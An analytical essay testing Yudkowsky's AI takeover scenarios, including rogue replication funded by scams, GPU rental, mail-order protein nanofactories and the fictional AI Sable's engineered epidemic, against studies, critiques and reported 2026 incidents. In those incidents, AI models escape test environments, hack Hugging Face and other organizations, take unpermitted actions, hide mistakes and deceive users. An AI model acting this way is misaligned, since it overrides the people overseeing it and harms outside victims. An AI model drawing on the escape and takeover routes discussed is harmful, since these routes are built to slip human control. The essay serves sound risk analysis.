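METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimated in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) how much escaped AIs might earn. If they captured 5 percent of the market for scams in which a criminal poses by email as an executive or supplier and asks for a payment, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 to $4 per GPU per hour, each $100 million would rent about 2,900 to 5,700 GPUs for a year, which is more than Sable's 2,000. METR found no decisive barrier to such an operation, but it assumed, and did not test, that AIs could win that share of the market.

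*RepliBench* (2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested some of these skills. It gave five models 86 tasks of 20 kinds, which involved obtaining money and computing power, copying model weights, and starting and maintaining new copies. Given ten tries at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 kinds, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on only the hardest versions. It did worst at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60 percent on its replication tests, compared with 5 percent for models from 2023. The tests took place in simplified settings where nobody was trying to find the AI and shut it down, so high scores are better evidence that a model could make a copy than that the copy would survive.

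Early attempts to have AI run an honest business went badly. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. A later round with newer models mostly made a profit.

Anthropic also tested AIs on financial software in *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025). The agents worked on simulated copies of programs that hold cryptocurrency. Among 2,849 recent programs with no known flaws, GPT-5 found two flaws that together would have yielded $3,694. Running it cost $3,476. An AI that reinvested its profit at that rate could expand by only about 6 percent a round, while Yudkowsky's rental example needs 100 percent. Models have since become cheaper and more capable, which widens the margin. But each flaw pays out only once, and the owners of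 these programs can run the same search first.

AI models have improved faster at hacking than at running shops. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, so that they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the gain in its ability to find them was unclear. Yudkowsky's expectation that AIs would be good at attacking software has held up well. He did not predict that defenders would get the strongest model first. An AI that escapes after they have repaired their systems will find fewer easy targets.

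### What escaped models have gained

The most serious known case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* dates the break-in to July 11 and reports that Hugging Face shut the models out two days later.

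The models obtained the test answers. OpenAI (2026) reported that they also used four accounts on other services, one to store data. It did not list money, rented chips or stolen weights among the things they obtained. The models kept none of their access. Hugging Face's staff stopped them with help from the company's own AI agents, which is some evidence that other AIs will help defenders. OpenAI then deactivated the most capable model, an internal prototype. It could do this because the model was still running on OpenAI's computers, whereas Sable's first step toward independence is to take its weights somewhere else.

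Reports differ on how quickly OpenAI noticed. The company wrote that its own security team discovered the unusual activity. But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI security engineer Michael Dalton said in a talk that staff did not realize the models had broken out until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* puts the delay at several days. That was long enough for the models to steal a set of answers, but far too short for a fleet of rented computers, billed monthly, to double in size.

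After the attack, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations, starting as early as April. One of these models planted malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money without authorization. The Center for AI Safety describes the damage as apparently limited. Anthropic attributed all three cases to a contractor, Irregular, that had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet. The cases are therefore evidence that models will attack outside systems when connected to the internet, but weaker evidence that they can escape a sealed environment.

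Other agents went unnoticed or unreported for longer. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes OpenAI agents that took over a German-language coding wiki and made more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onward. The wiki gave them a place to write, but no computing power or money. In September OpenAI published six more cases, all from training or evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* lists made-up data, actions taken without permission and attempts to hide mistakes, but no gains in money or chips.

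By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover them until months later. The delay matters more for Yudkowsky's argument than the information those agents reached, because an AI that went unnoticed for seven months could in principle go all the way from 2,000 rented chips to 256,000.

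METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the broadest collection, covering 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the records, so routine checks could have caught every case. METR judged that some incidents came close to what an AI would need to set up a minimal operation of its own, but that the agents' observed abilities fell well short of keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR collected most of these cases for a report on February and March 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and relied mainly on what companies chose to publish or had caught.

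## From ordered proteins to its own factories

An AI that rented or stole hundreds of thousands of GPUs would still depend on people for almost everything physical. At two kilowatts each, including cooling, 200,000 GPUs draw 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized gas power station. If the people who run the grid stopped work, the AI would soon stop too. Chip failures would take longer to stop it. If 5 percent of the chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would still be working after thirteen years. The AI could therefore run for a long time on chips people had made, but it would need people until it had its own power supply and, eventually, its own way of making chips.

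Even the richest companies cannot expand this industry quickly. New data centers have to wait for grid connections, and chip packaging, memory and power equipment are in short supply. An AI could take existing chips from their owners, but it would face the same shortages if it tried to make more. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* raises a similar objection to a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who imagined self-replicating robot factories covering the Nevada desert. Increasing the output of one advanced product requires increasing the output of everything that goes into it, starting with mined materials.

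### The mail-order example

Yudkowsky's way around this problem is a tiny, versatile factory that can make its own parts. In his 2008 chapter, he described how an AI might get one. The AI works out which proteins would fold into the parts it wants, orders the DNA for them online, and gets an unwitting person to mix the products. The mixture forms a crude molecular factory, which follows the AI's instructions to build a better one, and so on up to molecular nanotechnology. He allowed about a week for this, from when the AI could solve the protein folding problem. The proteins are a means to what he called "rapid infrastructure", tools that can change the physical world on the AI's timescale instead of a human one.

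In the 2013 version, Yudkowsky has the AI order proteins only after it has used up the quick gains from better software and existing servers. It then uses its molecular factories to build much faster processors, which give it computing power it could not get by taking over existing machines.

The 2022 version in *AGI Ruin*, as MIRI prints it, ends with the factory's products reproducing on sunlight and air, spreading around the world and killing everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound model", meaning that a powerful enough AI could do at least this much and would probably find something better. Showing that no AI could carry out the plan would therefore weaken his argument, because the plan would then set no lower bound, but showing that one step is clumsy or that an easier plan exists would not.

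Commenters on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a critique by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, disagreed about how much the failure of this example would weaken Yudkowsky's general claim. One compared him to a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert tells her the boilers are fine, she says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She may be right, but the other passengers should trust her a little less. Another commenter replied that the real prediction is that a saboteur is on board, and the boilers are only one thing he might attack. The first commenter has the stronger argument. If the failure of the ten best examples would make the general claim less believable, then the failure of one, especially the one Yudkowsky has used most, should make it slightly less believable.

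Yudkowsky and Soares also offer a safer lower bound on what is possible, based on existing life. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that algae are microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in every living cell, and a ribosome will build whatever protein its instructions specify. Proteins can in turn assemble other materials, such as bone and wood. Algae therefore show that tiny self-copying factories are possible. They are weaker evidence that anyone could get such factories to make computers and power stations, which no living thing has ever grown.

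### Hanson on self-sufficiency

In their debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a small factory could ever do without the rest of the economy. Yudkowsky imagined someone sending a modern computer back to 1950. He guessed that even the Soviet Union couldn't have used it to take over the world, because making more computers would have required chip factories that did not yet exist. But he said a future nanofactory with a library of designs "swallows its own supply chain", because it can make copies of itself.

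Hanson responded with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that futurists keep imagining small self-sufficient groups because people evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used, whereas modern wealth comes from a worldwide division of labor. He noted that a self-sufficient colony would be easier to found in Antarctica than in space, yet hardly anyone wants to found one there. He saw Eric Drexler's proposed molecular factories and the lone AI that outgrows the world as further examples of this imagined self-sufficiency.

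In "Whither Manufacturing?", posted a few days later, Hanson added that production does not generally become more local as technology improves. In industries that process bulk materials, the cost of a plant tends to rise with about the two-thirds power of its output. A plant with eight times the output then costs only four times as much, which halves the equipment cost per unit. Manufacturers also rely on expensive skilled workers, whom they would gladly replace with machines if they knew how, but they often don't fully understand how they achieve their quality.

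Yudkowsky accepted most of this. In an earlier reply he had observed that the typical computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialized machines, even though sending information costs almost nothing. That example is weaker now, because people send their hardest questions to AI models running on specialized chips in distant data centers. But an AI that wanted independence might accept an inefficient factory, much as a country at war pays extra to make its own weapons. Yudkowsky also thought it would need to make very little. He estimated that a cubic meter of molecular computers, using about a megawatt of electricity, could run more simulated human minds than there were living researchers for them to compete with. If so, the AI would need to make only one small, extraordinarily good product rather than reproduce the world economy.

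Hanson still doubted that a few mail-order proteins could lead to such a product. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes are "reasonably general molecular factories" and can replicate themselves. But they replicate only with the help of a whole cell, which supplies energy, raw materials and many other molecules. Yudkowsky also noted that most laboratories already sent out for their proteins, so an AI's order need not raise alarm. Even if a good cover story kept the supplier from asking questions, the proteins might not work.

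### Waiting for results

An AI has to wait for its orders to arrive, however fast it thinks. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky mentions suppliers that advertise a 72-hour turnaround. If each order depends on the results of the previous one, the delays add up as follows.

| Rounds of orders | Time that passes | Thinking time at 10,000 times human speed | Thinking time at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
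| 1 | 3 days | 82 years | 8,200 years |
| 10 | 30 days | 820 years | 82,000 years |
| 100 | 300 days | 8,200 years | 820,000 years |

In 2008 Yudkowsky allowed the AI a week, which is only enough time for two full rounds, so its first or second design has to work. He was also willing to defend a two-year takeoff, which would leave time for more than 240 rounds if the AI could stay hidden that long.

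An order can contain many designs, which saves a lot of time if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the AI has to complete five stages, each using the product of the last, and a single design has a 10 percent chance of working. Testing one design per round, it would need about 50 rounds, or 150 days. If it tested twenty per round and their failures were independent, each round would have an 88 percent chance of producing a working design, and the AI would finish in about 17 days. If all twenty shared a mistaken idea about the chemistry, the other nineteen would not improve the odds.

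Real designs for the same target tend to fail together. Chai Discovery, a company that designs antibodies with AI, reported in 2025 that about 16 percent of its Chai-2 model's designs stuck to their targets. The company tested up to twenty designs for each of 52 targets and succeeded with half of the targets. If designs failed independently, twenty tries at that rate would give at least one success for 97 percent of targets. A round took just under two weeks. At that pace and success rate, five stages would take about twenty weeks, and designing a protein to work as part of a factory is far harder than designing one to stick to a target.

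In a 2013 discussion of slow experiments, Yudkowsky granted that faster-thinking astronomers would mostly get more frustrated waiting for telescope time. But most laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, and he took this as a sign that thinking, not equipment, limits most research. This is true only up to a point. A laboratory open for 40 of the week's 168 hours could run about four times as fast by never closing, but after that its researchers would be waiting for the equipment, even if they thought ten thousand times faster.

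Yudkowsky also accepted that new instruments take longer to build than new software, so they might slow an AI's growth as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile. But he expected the delay to be short, because modern laboratories can already make proteins to order and have collected vast amounts of data. He pictured the AI as a civilization locked in a box with a slow internet connection, working out how to get the most from every message.

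Yudkowsky refers readers to his 2008 blog post "That Alien Message", in which he argued that people learn far less from their observations than they could. He suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. In *AGI Ruin* he gives a theoretical limit, with each bit of information ruling out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty well-chosen bits could therefore pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones. But reaching this limit requires data that distinguish between the possibilities. If nobody has measured how a molecule behaves on a certain surface, and the known facts are consistent with several answers, the AI has to calculate the answer or run the experiment.

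The calculation can be slow too. An AI with internet access could read the known laws of physics, but titotal points out that the equations of quantum mechanics are far too hard to solve exactly for large systems. Good approximate simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One commenter saw this as circular, because an AI might need molecular computers to do the calculations for designing them.

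Yudkowsky and Soares return to the problem in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website. They concede that experiments may limit an AI's speed, and compare this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the trip to 72 minutes, but even the fastest car leaves the hour of shopping. They then list ways an AI could spend less time on experiments. It could combine several tests in one and untangle the results afterward, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers already take a similar approach with space probes, designing them carefully because they can't keep launching new ones.

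Their historical examples give less support. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, but that saved only 13 percent of its planned fifteen years. They also point out that careful thinkers could accept general relativity before the eclipse observations of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This shows how much a good theory can get from old data, but astronomers had spent decades collecting that data, and few of the measurements needed for a molecular factory exist.

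Yudkowsky himself argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers could not train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times, so it would have to succeed with skills it had learned on other tasks. At three days per attempt, even a thousand failures in a row would take more than eight years. His example therefore works only if the AI can succeed at something entirely new in the physical world within a few tries.

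### AlphaFold and the missing factory

In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter". In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, and six years later nobody has built a molecular factory.

AlphaFold's success supports one part of his case. He recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without computers the size of planets, and AlphaFold did it on ordinary data-center chips. But its success also shows that predicting shapes was not the main obstacle to a factory. In the 2008 example, the AI also had to invent proteins that would do particular jobs together, which AlphaFold does not design. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he was describing what a superintelligence would do with the solution. His 2013 sentence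 is still hard to defend as a forecast about the technology, and AlphaFold should make readers more cautious when he describes another hard problem as mostly a matter of thinking.

Protein design has also advanced quickly. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold. Chemists have built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule, moves it and puts it down, and tiny "cars" that roll across a surface, but none of these machines can build a copy of itself. The cars move at up to 300 nanometers an hour, and titotal estimates that one would take about eight years to cross a finger at that speed.

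Titotal mainly criticizes the idea of what Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", bacteria-sized machines made of diamond-like material. A small group of researchers began trying to build such material a few atoms at a time in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. Most of their work was theoretical. In one early simulation, their best tool left its two carbon atoms on the surface only one time in five. The group's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, switched from diamond to silicon after ten months because diamond's surface was too hard to image. According to titotal, the project never placed even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface. He guesses that factories of this kind are at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

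This is good evidence that the problem is hard for people. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because titotal limits his discussion of AI to the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's estimate of a week is for a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, so both estimates could be right. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little agreement among experts on whether anyone can build such factories, or when, so expert opinion doesn't help in choosing between the estimates.

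Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a better way to argue about such claims. Researchers would define one technology exactly, specify the AI's abilities and equipment, and then estimate how long the AI would need. For the mail-order example, the most useful number would be how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence, and neither Yudkowsky nor titotal gives one.

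Paul Christiano raised a different objection in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. He did not dispute that some AI could eventually use nanotechnology to overpower humanity, but he expected earlier AIs either to have killed people by more ordinary means or to have transformed human research by then. The AI in Yudkowsky's example would therefore emerge in a world with much better technology and many other capable AIs. Developments since then fit this picture fairly well, because thousands of laboratories already use AI to design proteins. In 2008, though, Yudkowsky had already described how AIs of similar ability could bargain with one another, take over together and leave people out of the deal. Christiano's objection therefore makes a surprise attack by a single AI seem less likely, but it does not show that people would be safe from a group of AIs.

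### Factories that people build

For their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares chose a story that works without nanotechnology. The book calls nanotechnology their best guess about what a superintelligence would develop, but says the guess "isn't critical to the argument". The page *Resources for Part II* warns that each added detail makes that exact story less likely, even when many different stories lead to the same ending.

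Sable gets its factories by making people depend on it. According to AI in Context, it builds Sable-mini, a version of itself that specializes in biomedicine, and people come to rely on it for treatment during an epidemic that Sable secretly caused. In SuperSummary's account, a tenth of the world's population is dead after six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. A year later, factories are making humanoid robots to replace the dead. More people die as cancers caused by the disease return, and more robots replace them.

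People would build most of this new industry themselves, with their governments' support, so Sable needs neither secrecy nor a molecular factory. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, so the loss of a tenth of them would leave about 360 million jobs to fill. Filling a tenth of those within a year would take 36 million robots, which is daunting but not absurd given that the world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. However, the car industry took decades to reach that size, and robot makers would need motors, batteries and chips from suppliers who had just lost a tenth of their own workers.

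This version of the argument relies much less on nanotechnology but still relies on biology, because Sable has to design a disease and its treatments, and predict how both will behave in billions of people whom it cannot test in advance. It also needs years instead of a week. Yudkowsky observed in a 2008 discussion with Hanson about factories that a company can't run at full speed or close its human resources department until the last human worker has gone. Partial automation would similarly leave Sable dependent on people, who can still shut it down as long as they run even a few of the essential mines, power stations or chip plants. In the story they keep it running because they need it to treat their cancers.
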